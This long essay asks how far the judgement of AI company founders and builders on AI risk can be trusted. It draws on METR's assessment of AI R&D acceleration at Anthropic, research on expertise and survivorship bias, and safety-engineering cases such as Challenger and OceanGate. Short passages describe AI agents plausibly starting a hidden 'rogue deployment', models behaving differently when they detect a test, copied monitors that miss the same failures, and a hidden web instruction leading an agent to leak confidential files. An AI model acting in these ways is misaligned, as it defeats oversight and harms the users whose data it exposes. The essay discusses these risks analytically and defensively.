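In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for policy because a rule that suits one pace of development may come too late at twice that pace. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that before METR's assessment, most details about the technology and its risks had come from the companies themselves.

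Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It also saw records of computing power, headcount, Anthropic's own use of AI, and unreleased models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

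METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

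Some of this depended on models Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he thinks the internal models' scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. He noted that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it.

The cause of the acceleration was even harder to see from outside. Better scores can come from more chips, more researchers or more help from AI, and outsiders cannot tell which from the scores alone. After seeing the internal figures, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain.

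METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

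The gap between "not yet 2" and "about 2" is small and doesn't suggest that Anthropic lied. But a reader who deferred to the company in August would have been more confident than the company was.

### What Anthropic removed

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that the cuts had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

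Mowshowitz reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the removed material. Readers therefore know that METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration, but they cannot judge how hard METR looked or what it ruled out. The omission matters more because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, and another competent group might have read it differently.

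A British parliamentary committee then asked for the whole report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee. That seems right, apart from the risk of leaks, because Anthropic's stated worry was about rival developers.

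Disclosure laws have the same weakness. Lawfare examined four bills that would make developers publish their safety plans but let them remove trade secrets, and warned that this exception could defeat the bills' purpose.

Outsiders could learn a good deal from METR's conclusions, even with most of the evidence missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she judged from the public text that Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold is roughly progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

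A group of outside forecasters also changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration "very unexpected" and brought forward to 2027 their forecasts for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster who had expected such AI soonest of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These professional forecasters had been missing information that Anthropic's staff could look up, which is probably the best evidence for the builders' case.

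Mowshowitz argued that nobody should have been surprised, because people inside the laboratories had been saying loudly that their private information pointed this way. On that view, a listener who believed them would have reached the same conclusion sooner. But the listener would have had to know which builders to believe. In September Amodei wanted to slow down and Zuckerberg did not, though both could look at unreleased models. METR's figures gave people a reason to revise their views that did not depend on which founder they trusted.

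People who work inside a company can also misjudge what happens there. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR found the survey little help in judging the overall level of risk because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

An outsider with access can examine models at several AI companies, whereas a founder can examine only their own company's. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June. It concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. But METR got in by invitation, and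 with Anthropic it accepted limits on what it could publish, so this kind of access lasts only as long as the companies allow it.

### Does the founder know it, or the staff?

A founder who says "we have seen this in our models" is usually passing on what employees found. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the specialists Collins described also learn most of what they know about a project through conversation. The engineer who sets up test environments may know as little about training data as the chief executive does. Similarly, scientists who review each other's papers have rarely done the exact work they are judging. If people were qualified to discuss only work they had done themselves, hardly anyone at an AI company could discuss a whole model.

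A founder with a good manager's interactional expertise can question every team, compare their answers and, unlike any outside evaluator, order someone to investigate. A founder may well be the best witness on questions that involve several teams, such as whether safety staff can delay a release or what the company gave up to run a longer test.

But a manager's knowledge depends on what people report. Nobody could have told Amodei about the January break-in until August 2026, whatever he asked. The people who run tests are the ones to ask for details of how those tests fail. METR's assessors worked this way, interviewing staff and then going through the records.

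Collins's account also implies that outsiders can do only so much with access. He says that learning to talk with physicists as one of them was long and hard, and his most intense period among them lasted ten years. Eleven weeks would not have been enough for METR's staff if they had arrived knowing nothing about AI, but the group had been evaluating models for years. If Byrne's committee gets the full report, it will need someone with that kind of background to help read it. A legislator with access can stop deferring to a founder, but may then be relying on a different expert.

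### Can anyone carry out the rule?

People who would have to obey a rule often notice problems that its drafters miss. In August 2026, the US government had a voluntary framework under which developers could give it closed models for up to 30 days before release if the models were "state-of-the-art" and posed national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that officials had not clearly defined either term. A commentator might overlook that, but a builder has to decide whether next month's model is covered and, if engineers are still changing it, which version to hand over.

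Only a handful of companies took part when officials discussed the framework, and smaller laboratories feared that it would entrench the big ones. A large company can often withstand a delay or pay for a compliance team when a small one could not. The head of a large company may therefore honestly call a rule workable and still be wrong about most of the firms it covers. Officials who want to know what a rule costs need to ask companies of several sizes, preferably for figures.

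When builders say that something cannot be done, outsiders can sometimes test the claim by doing it. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that she was tired of hearing the industry, especially OpenAI, say that training data is too vast for anyone to know what is in it. In Deep Ignorance, her team studied how to filter dangerous material, such as information useful for making biological weapons, out of the data before training. According to the same article, OpenAI had itself screened training data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information.

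This shows that the industry's claim that "we can't know what is in our data" was too broad. A legislator who had accepted it might have given up on a rule that companies could follow. But filtering out one kind of material is much easier than listing everything in a dataset, so a law that required a full inventory might still be unworkable.

At other times a builder means that a rule would hurt the company. A California law, AB-2013, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners. Musk's company xAI went to court to block it. Tech Policy Press reports that xAI lost that bid in the trial court and appealed, arguing partly that the law violates its right to free speech. The law does not require developers to disclose source code or the model itself, and the article compares it to an ingredient label. LawAI, a legal research institute,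 was more sympathetic to companies, saying they have a legitimate interest in protecting a competitive advantage they worked hard for. It also said that choosing between that interest and the public's questions can be as much a political decision as a legal one.

xAI's engineers know better than anyone how much a rival could learn from such a summary. They have no special knowledge of how much the public's interest in seeing it should count.

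### Is starting an organisation like judging a risk?

Some of what founders learn would not show up in any records they handed over. In July Anthropic's managers had to choose between telling people about the break-ins quickly and finishing the search first. They told people quickly and had to add a case later. Under Senator Warner's bill, a company would have 72 hours to report the most urgent incidents. Someone who had managed such a search would probably advise legislators to expect mistakes in the first report and require a corrected one later.

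Founders also see how growth can weaken a company's good intentions. Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, an AI safety company that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator. He wrote in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that fast growth often makes it hard to hire only people who share the mission, and that it means giving votes to investors who put profit first. This kind of testimony could help a regulator decide how far to rely on a company's voluntary promises. Petersson also thought that builders were heavily underrepresented in AI safety, judging by his own attempts to hire them. He told readers to treat his views on the timing of advanced AI with caution because he did not research the subject.

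In November 2025 an organiser of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, argued more broadly that the field drives away would-be founders by giving them less status than researchers and prolific writers. The argument appeared in the blog post *AI safety undervalues founders*, written with help from ChatGPT. The number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year, which would produce about sixfold growth in eight years, while the organiser wanted the field to grow at least tenfold in that time. The organiser admitted to an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and to having less evidence than they would have liked.

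One reader asked whether the main examples of founders in AI safety were the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic. The organiser mainly meant the founders of research and training groups, such as METR. The organiser's argument was about who can make a field bigger, and it does not follow that those people should advise governments on how dangerous AI is.

The organiser even gave a reason to doubt it, conceding in the post that "founder-mode" is "somewhat anti-natural" to concern about AI. The organiser argued that people who are alert to catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, while winning over investors and shipping early products calls for a different temperament, but offered no data for this. If this is true, choosing advisers for their success as founders would tend to pass over the people who worry most, whether or not the worry is justified.

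A critic in the comments agreed that more people should start organisations but thought the best ones came from founders who also wrote a lot and had worked out their own understanding of the problem, although even that was not a great predictor. An ordinary start-up that misjudges its customers soon runs out of money, but a safety organisation can misjudge the danger and keep growing for years because funders and employers may want what it produces anyway. Its founder therefore has to provide the judgement that a market would otherwise help to supply. The organiser replied that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but did not have to publish research or write on forums to do so.

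They also disagreed about MATS itself. The organiser said standards had risen, pointing out that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that measures of technical ability had gone up. The critic thought participants had become worse, and claimed that half of them could not really explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The organiser disagreed, but accepted that participants now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and considered that an improvement.

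Both could be partly right, since a programme can get better at producing skilled engineers while its graduates think less about risk. The acceptance rate is weak evidence for either view, because it also falls when more people apply because they want a well-paid career. Another reader asked how anyone identifies good strategic judgement when the criteria people use seem so fuzzy, a problem that looking at a founder's headcount and revenue would not solve.

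## Does success with cars, rockets or software carry over to judging AI risk?

Elon Musk warned about AI for years before he ran a company that trained frontier models. Many people listened because he had already built rockets and electric cars when sceptics had said a newcomer could not. He now also learns about AI from xAI's staff, but much of his authority still comes from his rocket and car companies.

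Musk once gave a reason to doubt that his cars taught him much about dangerous AI. In a 2018 reply to Steven Pinker, reported by Morris, he wrote that general AI, unlike the AI in a car, has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". The second phrase refers to goals that are not limited to one task, such as driving. If the two kinds of AI differ that much, experience building one teaches little about the other. More general knowledge might carry over, such as a sense of how complicated machines fail and how to organise people to prevent it.

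Mark Zuckerberg is a useful comparison because he made his name in ordinary software. Facebook's early motto was "move fast and break things", which is a sensible way to run a website when engineers can fix what they break within hours.

### How far technical judgement travels

Collins and Evans are the main sceptics about expertise carried from one field to another, which they call referred expertise. They write that scientists "cannot speak with much authority at all outside their narrow fields of specialization". Their reason comes from an earlier paper, *Third Wave of Science Studies*, which asks why anyone should specially value scientists' advice if scientists have no special access to the truth. It answers that scientists have expertise, but that most of it does not apply outside their field.

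The Physics World reviewer replied by imagining a journal that needs a referee for a technical paper on gravitational waves and can choose between a physicist from another field and a sociologist who has learned to talk like a gravitational-wave specialist. The reviewer would choose the physicist, who knows basic physics and has experience with mathematics, instruments and data.

An experiment with historians suggests that both sides are partly right, because the general habits of the discipline helped and specialist knowledge helped further. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) describes how the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolution began. Historians without training in American history did worse than those with it, but the historians as a group did better than the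 students. The historians asked who had written each document and why, while the students judged the documents by their own experience.

A historian who reads about another country, or a physicist who referees another branch of physics, is still working close to their own field. Judging a language model is much further from rocket engineering, and Ballantyne reports that researchers are often pessimistic about the evidence that skills transfer between such distant fields.

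Musk's position is closer to that of a manager than a referee. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, drew on interviews with two people who had directed large projects in sciences where they had never done research, and concluded that such managers rely on referred as well as interactional expertise. This makes it plausible that a good manager of rocket engineers could learn to manage AI researchers, but two interviews cannot show how often such managers get things wrong.

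Collins, Evans and Weinel later divided referred expertise into two kinds in *Expertise revisited II* (2016). The first is technical knowledge from an old field, which counts in a new one only if the person has also become fluent in the new field. The second is skill at judging experts, which they call "referred discrimination" and which doesn't require that fluency. Their example is a manager who knows that scientists often loudly insist that their own approach is simple and ready while everyone else's will fail, and who knows when to discount such claims.

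Musk has spent more than two decades hearing engineers promise that things will work, so he is probably somewhat skilled at judging such promises, although his missed dates for self-driving cars suggest that he is better at discounting other people's optimism than his own. At xAI, this skill could help him question a team that says a model has passed its safety tests. It would help him much less in judging whether those tests cover the right dangers.

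### Trespassers and neighbours

Ballantyne calls experts epistemic trespassers when they judge questions in another field without the evidence or skills to do so well. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such benefit.

Most questions in AI safety policy require evidence or skills from several fields to answer well. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. Almost everyone who answers them is judging matters outside their own field, which he calls trespassing. This includes machine learning researchers who give opinions about regulation. Ballantyne thinks trespassers should usually either learn the other field or lower their confidence.

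Ballantyne expects many experts who judge questions outside their field to answer that their skills transfer, and an old experiment shows when that can be true. Experimenters taught one group of boys how water bends light, then had both that group and an untaught group shoot BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the taught group needed fewer shots to hit it again. The principle still applied because the boys were still shooting into water. Ballantyne says we couldn't count on the training to help with a liquid that bent light differently.

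A person usually cannot tell by introspection whether a skill has transferred to a new field. Ballantyne's remedy is to look for a track record in that field. For example, a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should demonstrate it by playing some. For Musk, the equivalent would be a list of specific, dated judgements about AI that other people could check. Landing a rocket is impressive, but it is part of a track record in a different field.

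Ballantyne thinks outsiders may investigate whatever they like, and that an outsider's view becomes more reasonable if a colleague from the other field has tested it and agrees. A founder may employ hundreds of AI researchers who could test the founder's views. But the founder chose them and can dismiss them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of someone who has nothing to lose by objecting.

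In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith objected to Ballantyne's argument by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That question is hard for Ballantyne to answer in the case of AI, because no profession has a long record of preventing AI catastrophes. A machine learning researcher who dismisses Musk as an outsider may not be an expert on AI risk either. But if nobody is an expert, everyone has a reason to be less confident, and Musk gains no authority.

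In a more detailed reply, *Epistemic neighbors*, the clinical ethicist Watson (2022) argues that many fields overlap and that people in neighbouring fields often have good reason to speak up. An interior designer cannot do a contractor's job but has seen enough of it to know when a contractor is lying about what is possible. Similarly, a founder who has run large computing systems may be able to tell when an AI company exaggerates the difficulty of keeping logs or restricting access to a model.

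Watson also describes how the drug company Eli Lilly set up a website, InnoCentive, and posted 21 problems that its chemists could not solve. Outsiders, including a lawyer who worked on chemical patents, solved just over a third of them. This is good evidence that outsiders have useful ideas, but the company's chemists could test a proposed solution, so they did not have to trust the lawyer's judgement. Engineers can also test a founder's proposal for containing an AI model, so it deserves the same openness, but nobody can run an equivalent test of a founder's claim that the chance of catastrophe is small.

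### When experience trains judgement

Psychologists have studied which kinds of experience produce judgement that others can trust. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who had spent his studying how well it can work, tried to find out where they disagreed. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, found that they agreed on most of it. Skilled intuition requires two conditions:

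1. The environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues to what is happening or what will happen next.
2. The person has had enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, however long they practise, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Firefighters usually meet both, but may not in a skyscraper with a kind of damage they have never seen.

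The two conditions give different answers for different parts of a founder's experience.

| Task | Are there reliable cues? | How much practice? | How good is the feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching rockets | Yes, because the physics does not change | Over a hundred launches a year at SpaceX | It comes within minutes and is hard to dispute |
| Releasing ordinary software | Yes for crashes, less so for effects on people | New releases every day or week | Crashes show at once, but harm to users may take years to show and stay in dispute |
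| Testing AI models | Some, but they may change with each new model | Frequent | Often quick, but sometimes months late |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | Nobody knows | None | None until it is too late |

Rocketry is close to ideal for learning from mistakes, because engineers can quickly find out what they did wrong and whether they have fixed it, which few people in any profession can do. In August 2008 SpaceX lost its third Falcon 1 rocket when leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. Engineers lengthened the pause between engine shutdown and separation, and the next rocket reached orbit less than two months later.

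Zuckerberg's experience is more mixed. A software company learns within hours whether a new feature makes people spend more time on its site, but researchers still argue about what years of social media do to teenagers. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when a professional is skilled at some parts of a job but not others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Both professionals and the people watching them have difficulty seeing where the skill ends.

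Founders get no practice with AI catastrophes, and a run of safe releases is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose each release of a frontier model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe. A company would still have about a 37% chance of releasing 100 models without one. At 3% per release, that chance would be about 5%. A founder with 100 safe releases has good evidence that the risk was not 10% each time, but little evidence about whether it was 1% or one in a million, which is the difference that matters for policy. The next model will also be more capable than the earlier ones, so their record may not apply to it.

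Such feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. They give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but did not wash his hands in between, and so infected them. Similarly, if an AI company skips a slow safety test, saves a month and suffers no disaster, its managers may conclude that the test was unnecessary, even if it guarded against something that happens once in 500 releases.

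Smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, give feedback, though it can arrive months late. People who handle them can become skilled at preventing more. It is less clear whether this teaches them to recognise the early signs of something much worse.

Kahneman and Klein report that engineers typically resist giving opinions outside their competence, because their work gives clear feedback and their errors have direct consequences. This offers some support for trusting builders, but founders have a different job, in which investors and journalists expect confident answers on a wide range of subjects. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so a legislator should not trust a founder more for sounding sure.

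Their conditions apply to intuition, which listeners have to take on trust. The conditions count against Musk when he asks people to rely on his sense of where AI is heading, but not against his argument to the governors about competition.

### What carries over to AI

Some engineering habits should still be useful, because the reasons for them do not depend on the type of machine. One is testing a system beyond its normal operating conditions before many people depend on it. Another is investigating a small failure until someone finds the cause. SpaceX did this with the Falcon 1, and an AI company can do it when a model gets round a restriction.

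Redundancy also carries over, but only if the backups fail independently. The Falcon 9's first stage has nine engines, and the rocket can lose one in flight and still reach orbit because one engine's failure usually does not make the others fail. Suppose an AI company uses two monitors to catch dangerous actions, and each misses one in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. If both are copies of the same model, they will tend to miss the same things, and the pair may be hardly better than one. An engineer will know to ask about this if they remember why redundancy works in rockets, and not only that it makes them safer.

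Building ordinary software gives a founder some experience with opponents who adapt, which building rockets doesn't. Spammers and hackers look for weaknesses in a social network and change their methods when a defence works, and people will attack AI models in the same way. Zuckerberg's company has dealt with such opponents for about twenty years, which is probably better preparation for AI misuse than anything Musk learned from rockets.

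Software companies usually release an update to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. That also works for an AI model that stays on the company's servers, as long as the harm is small enough to survive. But if anyone can download the model, as people could with Meta's Llama models, the company cannot recall the copies.

The largest difference is that nobody designs a trained AI model part by part. A rocket engineer can look up what a valve is for and how much pressure it should withstand, then test it alone. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and there is no specification for what each number should do. Engineers can write down how they want the whole model to behave, but they cannot check it one component at a time. This difference weakens Jensen Huang's comparison with chip-making. Nvidia's engineers can verify a chip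 because they know what each part is supposed to do, whereas an AI laboratory would first have to work out what to verify, however much it spent.

AI models are harder to repair for the same reason. SpaceX could change the timing of one event and leave the rest of the rocket alone. Training a model further to remove one bad behaviour can change its other behaviours, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

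An AI model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Someone from the car industry might therefore be quick to suggest monitoring AI models in real use as well as in the laboratory. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could look for the code. An AI model can develop similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and there may be no readable code to find.

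### Selection by success

Everyone in this debate has heard of Musk because his companies succeeded. Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, has spent much of his career on the mistakes people make when they learn only from winners. Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. But failed companies tend to disappear, so few people study them.

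This can mislead badly. In an invented example, 2% of 1,000 bold founders gain 100 units of money and the rest lose 1, while 30% of 1,000 cautious founders gain 10 and the rest lose 1.

| | Bold founders | Cautious founders |
|---|---|---|
| Number who succeed | 20 | 300 |
| Gain for each success | 100 | 10 |
| Number who lose 1 | 980 | 700 |
| Average result | (20 × 100 − 980) ÷ 1,000 = 1.02 | (300 × 10 − 700) ÷ 1,000 = 2.3 |

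Caution was the better policy, with more than twice the average gain and fifteen times as many successes. But the 20 richest founders were all bold. A legislator who asked them how to succeed would hear all 20 sincerely recommend boldness, but would not hear from the 980 people who could have warned against it.

The effect grows with competition. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, summarise a model by the organisation theorist James March in which, as more firms compete, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. They also describe a study of 8,297 acts in the American music charts. Acts with a top-20 hit did worse with their next single, on average, than acts whose hit had reached only places 22 to 30, because the biggest hits had depended more on luck, which did not repeat.

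Success stories seem to sway people even when they know the examples are biased. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful firms whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, then asked them to bet on a new firm. The participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. Still, 87% of those who had seen graduates bet on a graduate founder, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts, according to One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning*.

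If success selects for boldness, famous founders are probably more comfortable with long odds, on average, than the public is. When one of them calls a danger acceptable, that may reflect temperament as much as evidence. A warning from one of them is more surprising, so it should count for somewhat more. This is a reason to give a little more weight to Musk's warnings, but not to Zuckerberg's reassurances.

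Musk's supporters can reply that he has succeeded more than once, in payments, rockets and cars, and that people rarely get lucky three times. This is a good argument. Suppose one founder in ten is skilled and has a 20% chance of great success with each company, while the others have a 2% chance. After one great success, the probability that a founder is skilled rises from 10% to 53%, and after two it rises to 92%.

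But the successes are not independent. Musk used money from the sale of PayPal to fund SpaceX and invest in Tesla, and a famous founder can hire good engineers more easily. If a first success raises an unskilled founder's chance of a second from 2% to 10%, the 92% falls to 69%. In a summary of his own research, Denrell argues that even persistent high performance can indicate inferior ability when early winners keep gaining advantages.

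SpaceX's record is strong evidence that Musk can assemble and lead people who solve very hard engineering problems. The Falcon 9 has flown hundreds of times, and each flight could have failed in public. Luck and money may explain much of a founder's fortune, but they cannot keep a badly designed rocket flying. Musk's move from payments to rockets also shows that some of his ability transfers between fields.

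Musk's success did carry over, however, between fields where mistakes quickly become obvious. Customers abandon a payment service that loses their money, and a bad rocket explodes. His repeated success is good evidence that he learns fast from this kind of feedback, so his advice should be most useful on the parts of AI safety that provide it, such as containing models during tests and investigating incidents. He has had no more feedback than anyone else on how likely a catastrophe is when it has never happened before.

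## Is knowing how to build a system the same as knowing how to make it safe?

Airlines and nuclear plants cannot rely on repeated disasters to learn how to prevent them, so engineers in those industries developed a separate discipline called safety engineering. It identifies the ways a system can cause harm, estimates the risks and reduces them. Safety engineers look for what a system might do besides the job its designers built it to do. One person can learn both design and safety engineering, but designing systems gives only patchy practice in making them safe.

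Building a system and making it safe require different kinds of proof. A flight can prove that an aircraft flies, but not that it will never crash. Navaie (2026) draws the same contrast for AI in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI research shows what a model can do, usually with average scores, while safety research has to show what nobody can make the model do, even in the worst case. A model that handles 99.9% of requests properly would look excellent on a benchmark, but at ten million requests a day it would mishandle 10,000, and a safety engineer would want to know what those requests contained.

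Tests alone cannot show that a system is safe when failures are rare. As a rule of thumb, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use. American aviation guidance aims to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with the same confidence through flight tests alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft, so regulators also rely on analysis of the design. Navaie doesn't propose a similar limit for AI, because nobody yet has the accident statistics or a full list of the ways models fail.

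### What safety engineers do

In hazard analysis, engineers work backwards from the harm. They list the losses they want to prevent, the conditions that could lead to each loss, and the ways the system could get into those conditions. Then they look for safeguards that would prevent or catch each one.

An AI agent that reads a company's files and sends email could leak a customer's secrets to a stranger. This can happen whenever the agent has opened a confidential file and can write to outside addresses. The cause might be a hidden instruction on a web page, a carelessly granted permission, or two customers with similar names. Blocking outside email once the agent has opened such a file would prevent the leak in all three cases, and probably in others that nobody thought of. Someone who had only tested whether the agent wrote good emails would have had no reason to look for this risk.

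Some accidents happen even though no part has failed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, discusses the Mars Polar Lander in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). NASA lost the spacecraft in 1999, most likely because sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could do this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The sensors and the software worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

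Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts who use her method examine the commands that people and machines give each other, including those from managers and regulators. They ask what happens if a command is missing, comes at the wrong time or stops too soon. Anthropic's 2026 break-ins partly fit her account, because one setting was wrong but the other conditions that made it dangerous were normal for such a test.

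Safety engineers also have to persuade other people that a system is safe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to produce a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It states the argument's assumptions so that a reviewer from outside the project can challenge them.

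Safety specialists can be as complacent as builders, and a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, is unreliable if the people preparing it are unwilling to find problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that a plane with decades of service must already be safe.

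### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put the chance near 1 in 100, and managers put it near 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

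Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and about 22% by the engineers', almost 900 times as high. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. In a later analysis, it put the risk on the earliest flights at roughly 1 in 10, which suggests that even the engineers had been too optimistic.

The space shuttle Challenger was lost because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and NASA officials took the safe returns as a sign that the damage was acceptable. In one case hot gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through, and they described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge beam that is meant to carry a load without cracking. If the beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has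 no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

Many of the managers were engineers themselves. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold because the seals would stiffen. NASA officials objected. According to the commission's main report, a senior Thiokol executive then told Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation. His knowledge of the seals had not changed, but one of his engineers testified that the discussion had reversed, so that they now had to prove the launch was unsafe.

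Feynman suggested that the managers had either exaggerated to keep the programme funded or believed their own figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. A founder who directs technical staff faces the same pressure to secure funding and the same risk of not hearing what the engineers know.

Figures in Feynman's appendix also complicate the story of honest engineers and deluded managers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, estimated the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at the NASA centre that supervised Rocketdyne put it at 1 in 300, about 33 times as high. Feynman thought much better of the shuttle's software, which a separate group tested the way a suspicious customer would.

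### Titan

Stockton Rush, who co-founded and ran the submersible company OceanGate, is a closer match for a technology founder. He had a Princeton degree in mechanical and aerospace engineering, according to The Daily Princetonian (2023), and had worked on flight tests of the F-15 fighter, according to KTVZ. He wanted to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Most deep submersibles have a spherical hull, which spreads the pressure evenly but typically holds no more than three people. Rush chose a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends because it could hold five and was cheap to transport.

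The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, treated people who objected. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations, an experienced submersible pilot, listed 26 components that needed attention and argued for more tests of the hull. OceanGate fired him five days after he submitted the list. The director complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which never started its investigation, and OceanGate sued him.

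That March, submersible specialists drafted a letter to Rush warning that OceanGate's "experimental approach" could have consequences "from minor to catastrophic", as Marine Technology News reported. They objected mainly to his refusal to put the vessel through the industry's recognised certification process. The U.S. Coast Guard reports in one passage that more than 20 professionals signed the letter, but Marine Technology Society's *Message from MTS Leadership* states that the society's submarine committee never signed or sent it, although a member shared the draft with OceanGate. Rush knew what was in it, because he discussed it with the committee's chairman, who said they "agreed to disagree".

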